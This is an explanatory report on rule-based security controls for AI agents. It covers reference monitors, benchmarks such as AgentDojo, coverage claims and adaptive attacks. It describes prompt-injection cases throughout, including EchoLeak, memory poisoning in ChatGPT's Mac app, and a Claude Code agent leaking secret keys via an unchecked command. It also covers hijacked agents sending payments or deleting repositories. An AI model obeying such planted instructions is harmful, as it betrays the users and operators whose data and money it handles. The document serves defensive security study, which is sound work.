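# Rule-based security controls for AI agents: why they cover only some attacks, and how they can adapt

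## AI agents, attacks on them and the rules meant to stop them

Rule-based security controls for AI agents are checks outside the AI model that allow or deny an agent's actions based on explicit conditions. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which turn its text into actions such as making a payment, sending an email or running a command on a computer. Agents also read web pages, incoming email and other text from strangers, who can use it to steer them. Operators therefore use rules to limit what an agent can access and do, much as phone makers use permissions to limit an app's access to the user's files. These rules stop many attacks, but no published set stops every kind, largely because of how agents work.

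### The agent loop

People use the word "agent" loosely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent into a language model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment that the tools reach. Some tools only fetch information, for example by searching the web or reading a file. Others change something, for example by sending an email, overwriting a file or running a command.

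A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the loop. It combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of every available tool into one text. The model reads this text and responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the arguments to run it with. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text, and the model reads the whole text again. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for agents, includes tasks that need up to 18 calls in a row.

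The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the model in the same stream of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from information. Older systems can separate them. A processor can mark a region of memory as data so that nothing stored there runs as code. A database can accept a command with a blank for the customer's input and treat whatever fills the blank only as a value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, draws both comparisons and finds no equivalent for language models. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above those in a web page, and they put markers around outside text. Both measures help, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them.

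Agents sometimes need to follow instructions in the material they read, so telling them to ignore all such instructions would not work either. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to follow the payment instructions on the bill, and a programmer who points an agent to a manual wants it to follow the steps in the manual.

### Ways in

Prompt injection is the planting of text in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. The planted text may sit in an email, a shared document, a calendar entry or a web page. In the case that security researchers call EchoLeak, an email with hidden instructions led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out internal data, and the victim did not have to click on anything. (Some writers also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the hostile text comes in through the user's own input.)

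Attackers can also reach the model through tool descriptions. The harness shows the model a description of every tool, so an attacker who writes or alters one reaches the model even if the agent never uses the tool. Instructions planted in an agent's memory can make an attack last. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a case in which a hostile document or website got instructions into the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which from then on sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server. The app treated the stored memories as the user's own preferences but did not stop outside content from writing to them.

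Attacks can also come through add-ons and software that people install. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a new job, largely through written instructions. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so a malicious skill needs no disguise once someone has installed it. Software packages pose the same danger to coding agents, which may download and run an attacker's code as an ordinary part of building a program.

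Agents that work together read each other's messages, so a forged message can pass as one from another agent if the system doesn't authenticate senders. *Agentic Security*, a slide deck (Sotiropoulos, 2026), gives an example of this attack and one involving credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let an agent act on someone's account. In the second, a powerful token for the code-hosting site GitHub leaks to a less privileged agent when another agent hands it a task. An attacker who can talk to the less privileged agent can then have it publish or delete a private code repository, and GitHub accepts the request because the token is valid.

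Much of the industry sorts these dangers by the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose lists of common software risks serve many security teams as a checklist. It published this one in December 2025, and OWASP (2025) counts more than 100 experts and practitioners among its contributors. The ten entries, as Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set them out, are:

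1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of human trust in agents
10. rogue agents

The list mixes attack methods with outcomes. Memory poisoning is an attack method, while a cascading failure is an outcome that can have various causes, and an agent can go rogue without any outside attacker. One incident can therefore fall under three or four entries.

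### The reference monitor

Rules need a mechanism to enforce them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the standard design, the reference monitor, for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine and had to assume that some user was hostile. A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

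Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to test completely. The report then measured a commercial operating system of the day against these requirements. That system's supervisor program, if counted as the monitor, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

The requirement that the monitor run every time is now called complete mediation, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published three years after Anderson's work. They wrote, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority" (quoted on the teaching page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). They also named least privilege, which means that a program or user should hold only the permissions the job needs. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the parts that must work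 correctly for the protection to hold. In an agent, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, these are the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy (the set of rules) and the monitor. The model is not included, because designers assume that an attacker may already have compromised it and consider what it could then do.

That assumption makes rules attractive. It is hard to predict whether a given model will fall for a given trick, but an operator can read a rule and work out what it will allow.

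### What the rules check

Rule-based controls differ mainly in which part of an action they check. The right-hand column below gives an example of each kind for an agent that pays a small firm's bills.

| Control | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The name of the tool | The agent may read files and make payments, and may not change the bank password |
| Argument limits | The values in the tool call | The payee must be on the saved list, and the amount at most €500 |
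| Roles | On whose behalf the agent acts | For a junior clerk, the agent may prepare a payment but not release it |
| Operating-system sandbox | The files, programs and network addresses that the agent's software reaches | Only the folder of bills and the bank's server are within reach |
| Content filter | The text that goes in or comes out | No outgoing message may contain a card number |
| Data-flow rule | Where a value came from | An account number from an email may not become a payee |

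Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had a rule that checked a command's name but not its arguments. The agent asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran one network-testing command without asking, whatever the arguments. Text planted in a code file was enough to make the agent leak secret keys through that command.

Sandboxes work at a lower level than the other controls. An operating system can keep a program out of a folder, but it cannot distinguish a payment to the landlord from a payment to a thief, since both are encrypted traffic to the same bank. Data-flow rules need a record of each value's origin (its provenance), which is hard to keep accurate when a language model mixes everything it reads.

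The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, which give the same verdict on the same input, from probabilistic ones. Content filters can be either. A filter that looks for sixteen-digit numbers is a rule, but many filters are classifiers, models trained on examples of past attacks. Some operators also use a model-based judge, a second language model that decides whether an action is acceptable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to putting such a judge in the monitor's place, because nobody can specify in advance what it will permit and hostile text can manipulate it too. The Forum recommends using both kinds of control together, because deterministic controls alone may limit an agent's usefulness too much. The two positions overlap, since the paper also supports using models as helpers if an independent check makes the final decision.

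### One payment, step by step

In one task in AgentDojo's banking suite, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. Suppose the bill is for €84 from the electricity company, and the policy is the one in the table, which allows payments of at most €500 and only to saved payees.

1. The model requests the file-reading tool and gives the name of the bill. The monitor finds the tool on the allowlist and the file in the permitted folder, so the harness opens it.
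2. The text of the bill joins the stream. This monitor judges actions only, so nothing has examined the bill for planted instructions.
3. The model requests a payment, with the electricity company's account number and the sum of €84 as arguments. At this point the request is only text, and no money has moved.
4. The harness passes the request to the monitor. The monitor compares the tool, the payee and the amount with the policy, which nothing written in the bill can change.
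5. All three conform. The harness sends the payment to the bank, records it in a log and adds the confirmation to the stream.

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the bill. One of the planted goals in the same suite is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. If the model follows this instruction, step 3 produces a request to send, say, €2,000 to an account that nobody has saved. The monitor denies the request on two grounds and returns a refusal, so no money is sent even though the attack changed what the model did.

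The rule also blocks some legitimate payments. When a new plumber sends an honest bill, the monitor denies the payment because the plumber's account is not on the saved list. This is a false denial, meaning a legitimate action that the control blocks.

### Measuring attacks and controls

Researchers measure how often each outcome occurs by running agents against planted attacks in a mock environment. Work on rule-based controls most often uses AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built with four settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, each of which states an attacker's goal. Within a setting, every user task is paired with every injection task. The bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 pairs, and the four settings have 629 in total. Before each run, the software puts the attack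 text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the mock bank or mailbox to see whether the money moved or the message went out. The team didn't use a language model to judge the results because an attack that fooled the agent might fool that model too.

They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

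Invented results for the bank show how these measures relate. Without any control, the agent completes 14 of the 16 tasks, a utility of 87.5 percent, and attacks succeed in 36 of the 144 pairs, or 25 percent. When the operator switches on the saved-payee rule, 9 attacks still succeed, or 6.25 percent, and these are the residual attacks. Utility drops to 12 of 16 tasks, or 75 percent. If the 16 tasks took 60 legitimate tool calls and the rule blocked 3 of them, the rate of false denials is only 5 percent, but a single blocked call can make a whole task fail. The rule is excellent at stopping attacks, but it may not suit a user who needs to pay a new payee, such as a plumber.

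The same tension appeared in the original experiments. A classifier that stopped the agent whenever it detected a possible injection raised so many false alarms that utility fell badly. A simple tool filter did much better. The model chose the tools it would need before reading any outside content, and the software withheld the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5 percent. The filter helped mostly when the user's task needed only reading and the attack needed to send or change something.

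Those numbers are out of date, since the best models of 2024 completed fewer than two thirds of the tasks even with no attacker present. The benchmark is still in use. The US AI Safety Institute extended it for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which documents a version for the British government's testing software. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the benchmark's size at over 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four settings.

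But AgentDojo mainly tests attacks that arrive as hostile text in tool results. A good score is no evidence of protection against a poisoned package or a stolen token, and the 2024 version did not test agents that carry context from one task to the next. The wider research has a similar focus. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and tool hijacking still dominate, while existing benchmarks underrepresent long tasks and attacks that persist in an agent's stored state.

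## What it means for a control to cover an attack

Vendors, standards bodies and researchers use "cover" to make three different claims about a control. The weakest is mapped coverage, which means that somebody has listed the control against a category of attack, such as a payee list against "tool misuse" in the OWASP Top 10. A team can establish this with a spreadsheet. A stronger claim is tested coverage, which is the share of attempted attacks that the control stopped in a stated test. The strongest claim is that the control stopped nearly all of the attacks in the test.

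Even a figure from testing depends on which attacks the tester counts. In the invented bank results above, 36 of 144 attacks succeeded without the saved-payee rule and 9 succeeded with it. The operator can truthfully report that 135 of the 144 attacks failed with the rule in place, or about 94 percent. But 108 of those would have failed without it, because the model ignored the planted text or failed to carry out the theft. The rule stopped 27 of the other 36, or 75 percent.

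With recent models, the gap between the two ways of counting can be much larger. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, a fixed attack used for comparison succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Even a control that does nothing would look nearly perfect on that test.

### One toolkit, two standards of evidence

Microsoft has published both a mapping of its Agent Governance Toolkit's features to known risks and a much harsher assessment of the same product. The toolkit, released in April 2026, is free software that puts a policy engine between an agent and its tools. Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), presents it as the first toolkit to address all ten risks on OWASP's agentic list with deterministic enforcement. The post pairs each risk with a feature, such as signed plugins for the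 supply chain and an encrypted protocol for messages between agents. For goal hijacking, the feature is an intent classifier, which is hard to reconcile with "deterministic" if the word means that an operator can work out the verdict in advance.

A longer mapping, Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, marks all ten risks "Covered". Its example of protection against goal hijacking is a few lines of code in which a read-only policy blocks an agent's request to delete a production database. This control is useful, but it would not stop a hijacked agent that only reads data.

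The harsher assessment, Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), uses a different OWASP list, which covers language-model applications in general. Microsoft ran two independent scans of the code, cited the exact lines behind each mitigation and tried to bypass every one. It rated nine of the ten risks as partly mitigated and none as fully mitigated. The tenth, model theft, is out of scope because the toolkit doesn't host models.

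Detection mechanisms existed for nine of the ten risks. For six of the ten, though, Microsoft found the same structural fault: the code that detected a problem stood alone, and nothing in the usual enforcement path called it or acted on what it reported. Some examples:

- None of the adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks called the prompt-injection detector before an action. The detector also screened only input and ignored the results that tools return, which is where the planted text in AgentDojo arrives.
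- The component that tracks an agent's token use issued warnings when the agent exceeded its budget, but never blocked anything.
- The supply-chain scanner produced findings that no blocking step used.
- A check that ran after each action measured how far the output had drifted from a baseline, and then approved it every time.
- The kill switch, which the agentic mapping lists against rogue agents, worked only when a person entered a command.

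Most of the simple rules were connected and did block actions, unlike most of the more sophisticated detectors. The working rules included the tool allowlist, the cap on the number of tool calls, the requirement for human approval and a gateway that denies a tool call if its own checks fail. In the integration with Microsoft's own Agent Framework, the detector for rogue agents could also stop an agent.

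Microsoft says it separated detection from enforcement intentionally, because operators should decide what to enforce, but it recommends that the toolkit provide optional connections between the two. Until it does, an operator who read "Covered" and installed the software would still have to write some of those connections. Microsoft also concedes that the agentic mapping uses a lower standard, "capability presence", and expects that a similar test of that mapping would find comparable gaps. The assessment is internal, not an audit, and it describes version 1.1.0, so later releases may have closed some of the gaps.

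A perfect test score can also overstate how many attacks a control covers. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) presents a system that requires a valid cryptographic signature and a matching policy for every operation an agent requests. The paper reports that the system caught every violation in 174 test cases with no false alarms, and that it protects against 9 of 10 OWASP risks, which is about 19 cases per risk on average. Even if all 174 cases had been attacks drawn at random, a control that misses 1.7 percent of attacks would have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score, and attackers do not choose at random. The system also relies on its operators to write the policies. A signature proves who requested a payment and that nobody altered the request, but whether the payment is allowed depends on the operator's policy.

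### The published evidence, pair by pair

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review that counted how much of the field's claimed coverage has been tested. The review screened 186 sources, with a cutoff in July 2026, and kept 98: peer-reviewed papers, preprints, security advisories and incident reports. These yielded 284 distinct attacks, sorted into eight classes, and 452 distinct safeguards. Two attacks count as distinct if they work by different mechanisms or if, for example, the attacker needs different access. Attacks that differ only in wording or victim model count as one, as does the same trick delivered by email and by web page.

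Truong-Le and colleagues then recorded which safeguards the sources matched with which attacks. The 284 attacks and 452 safeguards could form more than 128,000 pairs, most of them pointless. They kept a pair only if a source explicitly linked the safeguard to the attack or tested one against the other, which left 660. They did not assume that a safeguard that works against one attack also works against other attacks in the same class. They gave one of three ratings to each pair that a source had tested and left the rest unrated.

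| Rating | Meaning | Pairs | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The safeguard addresses the core of the attack, and little gets through under the conditions tested | 32 | 4.8% |
| Partial | It clearly reduces attacks or damage, but leaves important ways around it or needs restrictive assumptions | 107 | 16.2% |
| Limited | Protection is weak, indirect, brittle or heavily dependent on assumptions | 139 | 21.1% |
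| Not evaluated | A source links the two without testing them together | 382 | 57.9% |

So 278 pairs, or 42 percent, had a direct test behind them, and 11.5 percent of those earned a strong rating.

The review's cases illustrate the lower ratings. One source planted instructions in a tool's description and tried to catch them with a filter built on a safety classifier, which was rated limited. The same source proposed that the agent correct itself afterwards, which was rated partial because it may reduce the consequences but does not prevent the initial compromise. Another source poisoned the documents that an agent searches and tested two defences: a filter for odd-looking text and a step that rephrases the user's query. Both were rated limited.

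None of those four safeguards is a rule in the sense used here. The 452 safeguards include trained detectors and changes to the model itself as well as allowlists and sandboxes. The paper reports one set of ratings for all of them, so the 11.5 percent is not a success rate for rule-based controls.

Truong-Le and colleagues class 247 safeguards (55 percent) as preventive, meaning they are designed to keep hostile material out or stop the agent from selecting it. These include tool allowlists and permission design. Another 141 only detect attacks. Only 48 (11 percent) are containment controls, which limit the damage once an attack has worked. These include sandboxes, least privilege and network restrictions.

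Fewer safeguards cover the later stages. Fourteen repair a compromised system, for example by cleaning its memory, and two support recovery after an incident, for example by revoking a malicious component or warning others who installed it. The literature offers very little help to an operator who discovers a poisoned memory entry and has to work out which past actions relied on it and which other systems received the results.

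The counts are less reliable than they look. Two people coded the sources independently. One recorded 412 safeguards and the other 218, and only 172 of these matched. On the matched records, they agreed about a safeguard's type 69 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed only 41 percent of the time on what the safeguard protects. Adjudication then resolved the differences by checking the source documents. The paper reports no agreement figure for the strong, partial and limited ratings, and it doesn't say what number counts as "little" residual attack success. A second team might well switch a dozen pairs between strong and partial, which would change the results noticeably because only 32 pairs are rated strong.

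Truong-Le and colleagues caution that their figures describe the published evidence and don't measure how common the attacks are or how well deployed systems resist them. For example, the data would not include a bank that uses a strict allowlist but has never published a paper about it.

### What the tests leave out

Tests can show that a control covers only the kinds of attack they include. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), King, Zhang and colleagues built one of the more varied test sets, with 4,047 recorded agent sessions. Each session includes the agent's transcript and a log of the requests the agent's software made to the kernel, the core of the operating system. They compared the set with 25 categories from two OWASP lists, one for language-model applications and one of 15 threats to agents.

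According to the paper's abstract, the set covers 14 of the 25 categories. An appendix lists 11 categories as represented, 3 as partly covered and 11 as absent. "Represented" means that the set contains at least one attack of that kind, not necessarily every variant. Each session runs a single agent in its own container, so the set has no forged messages between agents and no rogue agent among others. It also has no identity system to deceive and no attacks aimed at a human supervisor. A control could do well on all 4,047 sessions without being tested against any of these threats. The recordings are also used to test whether a detector can recognise an attack afterwards, but recognising an attack doesn't show that a control would have stopped it.

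Another large gap is in testing for attacks that take effect over time. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers, from a search that ended in April 2026, by seven parts of an agent system and four timescales. The timescales range from attacks that work immediately to those that lie dormant or build up slowly. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks Chu examined tests dormant attacks or attacks that carry over from one session to the next. Yet 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and document stores that Truong-Le and colleagues collected take effect only when the agent later retrieves the poisoned item. A vendor can quickly map a control to memory poisoning, but buyers have no common test for comparing two such controls.

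Chu also placed published defences on the grid, and they cluster where the published attacks do. Seven of the 28 cells have no defences, and Chu counts documented attacks in three of those. One of the three contains attacks in which a poisoned outside component affects later sessions. Three looks low, because the survey elsewhere places six papers on backdoors in a model's weights in a fourth cell without defences. Chu did the coding alone and says each cell's count is accurate only to within one paper, so the clustering is more likely to hold up in a recount than any single number. Chu calls the map an upper bound on coverage because it records what papers claim to cover.

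Many organisations take their controls from security frameworks, which are guidance documents with gaps of their own. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic guidance scored highest, at 65.3 percent. The abstract also states that no framework reaches majority coverage of any single category, which seems to contradict that figure.

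The way the percentage is calculated may explain this. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum, then 65.3 percent corresponds to an average of 1.96, just under the 2 that the team treats as the minimum to expect, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33 percent. The threat list is also debatable, since the team drew it up with generative AI and had a specialist review it. A framework "covers" a threat by discussing it, which is a weaker sense of the word than in even a vendor's mapping.

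### Attackers who adjust

Most published results come from fixed attacks, which researchers choose without regard to the control under test. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else, so these results tend to overstate protection, sometimes greatly.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks in AgentDojo with adaptive attacks, which observe each outcome and revise the planted text. Defences that had let through few of the fixed attacks let through up to 50.0 percent of the adaptive ones. The test used one small model, with about four billion parameters, and the defences named in the paper are detectors and specially trained models. In *AutoDojo*, generated attacks also brought the success rate back to a meaningful level against most of the defences that had suppressed a fixed attack.

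Rules could do better here, because an attacker can't change the list of saved payees by rewording an email. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which an automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks.

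The filter's task was fairly easy, however, because it had to keep planted secrets out of the model's replies, and what counted as a secret didn't depend on who asked. Rules about payments or emails are harder to get right because they have to separate harmful actions from legitimate ones that may look just like them.

The evidence for controls on actions is limited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined defences that sit outside the model, including reference monitors, and found that most of their headline results come from tests against fixed attacks. Some developers have attacked their own systems, but nobody has run the systematic, independent tests that defences inside the model have faced. The paper calls it "unknown" whether a reference monitor can withstand an attacker who optimises against it.

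A failed attack is also weak evidence of coverage. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, ran an attack tool that is supposed to learn from its target's responses, but the tool got no signal to learn from. The paper therefore limits its claims to fixed attacks and leaves adaptive attacks as an open question.

### Missing tests or weak controls?

A defender of rule-based controls could object that these low numbers reflect how much researchers have tested more than how good the controls are. If 382 of the 660 pairs have no test, the 32 strong ratings are only a minimum.

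That is right, but the review's counts limit how much difference it could make. Even if all 382 untested pairs turned out strong, the total would be 414 of 660, or 63 percent, because the other 246 pairs have been tested and fell short. If the untested pairs instead performed like the tested ones, about 76 of the 660 would be strong.

The second estimate is more plausible than the first, but the tested pairs are not a random sample. Researchers presenting a new attack have reason to show that it gets past a few existing defences, which lowers the ratings, while those presenting a new defence can test it against the attacks they built it for, which raises them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Some of the strong ratings may also come from tests that used fixed attacks, and would not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

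The objection is strongest for the controls that matter most here. The review does not rate rules separately, no one has independently tested reference monitors against determined attackers, and the benchmarks in Chu's survey leave out attacks that span several sessions. In these areas, a low count of proven protection is not evidence that the controls are weak, but it also gives operators no reason to rely on them.

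Reading the code can reveal some weaknesses without any test. Microsoft found the gaps in its toolkit largely this way. A detector that nothing calls will stop no attacks, however well it might score on a benchmark. An operator can look for such gaps by tracing each type of action from the agent's request to the line of code that could refuse it.

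## Attacks that look the same as ordinary work

A rule can sit in the path of every action and still let attacks through, because what it reads may not distinguish them from ordinary work. The reasoning is short:

1. A rule decides from the features it reads, such as the tool's name, the payee and the amount.
2. Some harmful actions share all of those features with harmless ones.
3. So the rule must either allow both or deny both.

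*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines and stores the passwords they need. An engineer's agent may read one of these passwords to find out why a program won't start, while an agent following an attacker's instructions may read the same password to steal it. The two commands can be identical, so a rule that checks only the command can't allow one and deny the other.

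If a rule can't distinguish a harmful command from a harmless one, allowing both lets an attack through, and denying both blocks legitimate work. Denying them at random doesn't help. A rule that denies such commands with probability *d* blocks harmless ones with probability *d* and misses harmful ones with probability 1 − *d*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

Whether the operator should allow or deny these commands depends on how common attacks are and what each error costs. Suppose a theft costs €2,000 and a false denial costs €1 of an engineer's time. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, allowing them all costs an average of €0.20 per command, while denying them all costs about €1 per command. If one in 1,000 is an attack, allowing them all costs an average of €2 per command, so the operator should deny them.

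*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that if two situations give an agent the same information, including the results of any checks it has run, the agent must take a given action with the same probability in both. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) extends the result to added safeguards. A new line in the prompt, a gate in front of the tool and a second model that verifies the action all fail to distinguish the two situations if they read only the transcript the agent already had. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves a version for teams of agents, in which adding members or rounds of discussion doesn't help if the team as a whole still has the same information in both situations. None of these proofs shows how many real attacks give an agent the same information as ordinary work.

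### The same action in different contexts

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, treat security as a relation between an action and its context. One of their examples is an instruction to delete a certain file, which is tidying up if the user gave it and sabotage if a stranger did. By context they mean the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, its memory, the state of the systems it works on, the sources it has authenticated and a map of who may access what. In their definition, an action is secure only if four conditions hold:

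- The agent is pursuing a goal that the user set and the operator permits.
- This particular action serves that goal.
- The instruction behind it came from a source entitled to give it.
- Any information it moves goes only where permissions allow.

A tool allowlist checks only the tool's name, so it cannot test any of these directly. More elaborate gates also have difficulty testing the second condition. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), which presents one such gate, acknowledges that checking authority does not show whether a permitted action serves the user's intent.

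The third condition is hard to write down. A cooking agent should follow a recipe website's instruction to bake something at 350°F, even though nobody has authenticated the website. Siu and colleagues therefore waive the condition when the action serves the user's goal. But they also describe a recipe page with text that determines which of the user's payment cards the agent charges. They call this a violation, although their formula as written would allow it: buying the ingredients serves the user's goal, so the waiver applies. A control with access to the whole context could therefore still need a better definition of a violation.

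It would also need facts that no current system can reliably supply, such as which piece of text caused the model to act. Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions that would provide these facts and accept that real systems can only approximate them.

### Eight kinds of attack against layered rules

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how well layered rules work. It simulates a system in which the agent only proposes actions and a separate program decides whether to allow them. The 2,000 generated requests consisted of 1,093 attacks from eight families, 555 requests that deserved approval, and 352 that broke an access rule without malice. The simulation used no language model, and each request was a structured record with fields such as the requester's role, the tool and the sensitivity of the data.

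The team ran the same requests through six configurations. The first used only roles. Each role had a list of tools, and only administrators could access restricted data. It blocked 737 attacks, or 67.4 percent. The second added tenant binding, which limits a request to data belonging to the requester's organisation, and blocked 790. The third used an external policy engine, which also required a minimum level of trust for delegated requests and denied any request with a risk score above 75 out of 100. It blocked 815.

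The last three configurations added cryptographic checks. One verified a signature on the requester's credentials, one verified a report that the software about to carry out the action had not changed, and one did both and signed a record of every decision. Each blocked 823 attacks, or 75.3 percent.

All the layers together stopped 86 more attacks than roles alone. Tenant binding stopped 53 of these and caused no false denials. The policy engine stopped another 25 but denied 26 of the 555 legitimate requests, or 4.7 percent. When Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten generated sets, roles alone prevented an average of 70.5 percent of attacks, and all the layers together prevented 77.5 percent.

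The totals conceal large differences between the families.

| Attack family | Attempts | Blocked by roles alone | Blocked with every layer on | Still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 145 | 52 | 61 | 57.9% |
| Policy conflict | 77 | 32 | 40 | 48.1% |
| Prompt injection | 206 | 105 | 110 | 46.6% |
| Tool abuse | 192 | 150 | 152 | 20.8% |
| Data exfiltration | 130 | 117 | 117 | 10.0% |
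| Privilege escalation | 151 | 151 | 151 | 0% |
| Credential compromise | 101 | 92 | 101 | 0% |
| Cross-tenant access | 91 | 38 | 91 | 0% |

All 270 attacks that got through were requests for a permitted tool, at a permitted level of sensitivity, within the requester's own organisation. Only the risk score could have distinguished them from legitimate requests, and it exceeded 75 for 2.7 percent of all attacks. One of the score's four components, the risk attached to the user, was a random number in this test and so added only noise.

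Eight attacks got past every rule except the cryptographic checks. Their role, tool, organisation and level of trust were all ordinary, so the other rules did not flag them. Verifying signatures gave the system one more feature to check, and the attacks differed from legitimate requests on that feature.

The percentages in the table depend heavily on how Ali and colleagues generated the attacks. They gave each family its defining features and chose the rest at random. Roles alone probably stopped 52 of the memory-poisoning attempts only because those attempts happened to include a forbidden tool or restricted data. An attacker who knew the rules would avoid both, so the rate could be higher than 57.9 percent. The same team designed the attacks, the baseline and the policy, and it did not test any published defence for comparison. It presents the results as a description of what such rules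 can detect, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

### Turning up the strictness

An operator can always block more requests by lowering the risk threshold. At a threshold of 25, the policy engine blocked 99.9 percent of attacks and 89.9 percent of legitimate requests. At 50, it blocked 91.7 percent of attacks and 37.7 percent of legitimate requests. At 60, it blocked 83.0 percent of attacks and 18.6 percent of legitimate requests. Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 changed little, because no attack scored above 85.

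Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks and denied 77 more legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that an operator should lower the threshold if one successful attack is worse than about 0.84 false denials. Almost any operator would accept that trade-off, but it reflects a test set with about two attacks for every legitimate request. If an operator saw one attack per 1,000 legitimate requests and the error rates stayed the same, the change would deny about 1,650 more legitimate requests for every additional attack it stopped.

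### The same pattern in AgentDojo

Ali and colleagues also wrote two rules for AgentDojo, a benchmark of mock offices and banks. The first required every recipient or other destination to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. The second required high-risk actions, such as deletions, to have a matching word in the user's request. The team finalised both rules before the test and did not adjust them afterwards.

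This test also ran without a live model. The software checked the tool calls in AgentDojo's reference solutions against the rules, as if the agent had obeyed every planted instruction. The test used a version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs. Of the 588 pairs in which the attacker's goal required a call that changes something, the rules blocked 523, or 88.9 percent. The other 361 pairs were unsuitable for this method, mostly because the benchmark contains no reference calls for the attacker's goal. A pair counted as blocked if the rules denied at least one of the attacker's calls, so a different series of calls might still have reached the goal.

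The rules blocked 99 percent of the attackers' goals in the office workspace and the bank, 75 percent in Slack and 66 percent in the travel agency. In the Slack attacks that got through, a phishing link went to a real colleague listed in the directory, and only the content of the message was harmful. In the travel agency, the attacker wanted a calendar entry or a hotel review, which had no suspicious destination for a rule to detect.

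The rules left 91 of the 97 user tasks intact. In five of the six failures, the agent had to invite someone to Slack using an email address it read from a web page. A rule that checks the request and the directory cannot distinguish such an address from one that an attacker has planted. Changing the rule to allow addresses from web pages would also allow the attacker's.

### Whether more rules would help

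To test whether these gaps exist just because the rules are incomplete, Yang added rules for cloud services and software deployment to AgentTrust, which already had 170 rules. Yang wrote the new rules using development data, then scored them on 189 actions held back for the purpose. The test separates threats with a fixed signature, such as a command that erases a whole disk, from threats that depend on intent. For each action, the system had to allow it, allow it with a warning, send it to a person or block it.

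The new rules raised accuracy from 48 to 56 percent. In three categories that Yang considers dependent on intent, they changed nothing:

| Category | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| System monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |

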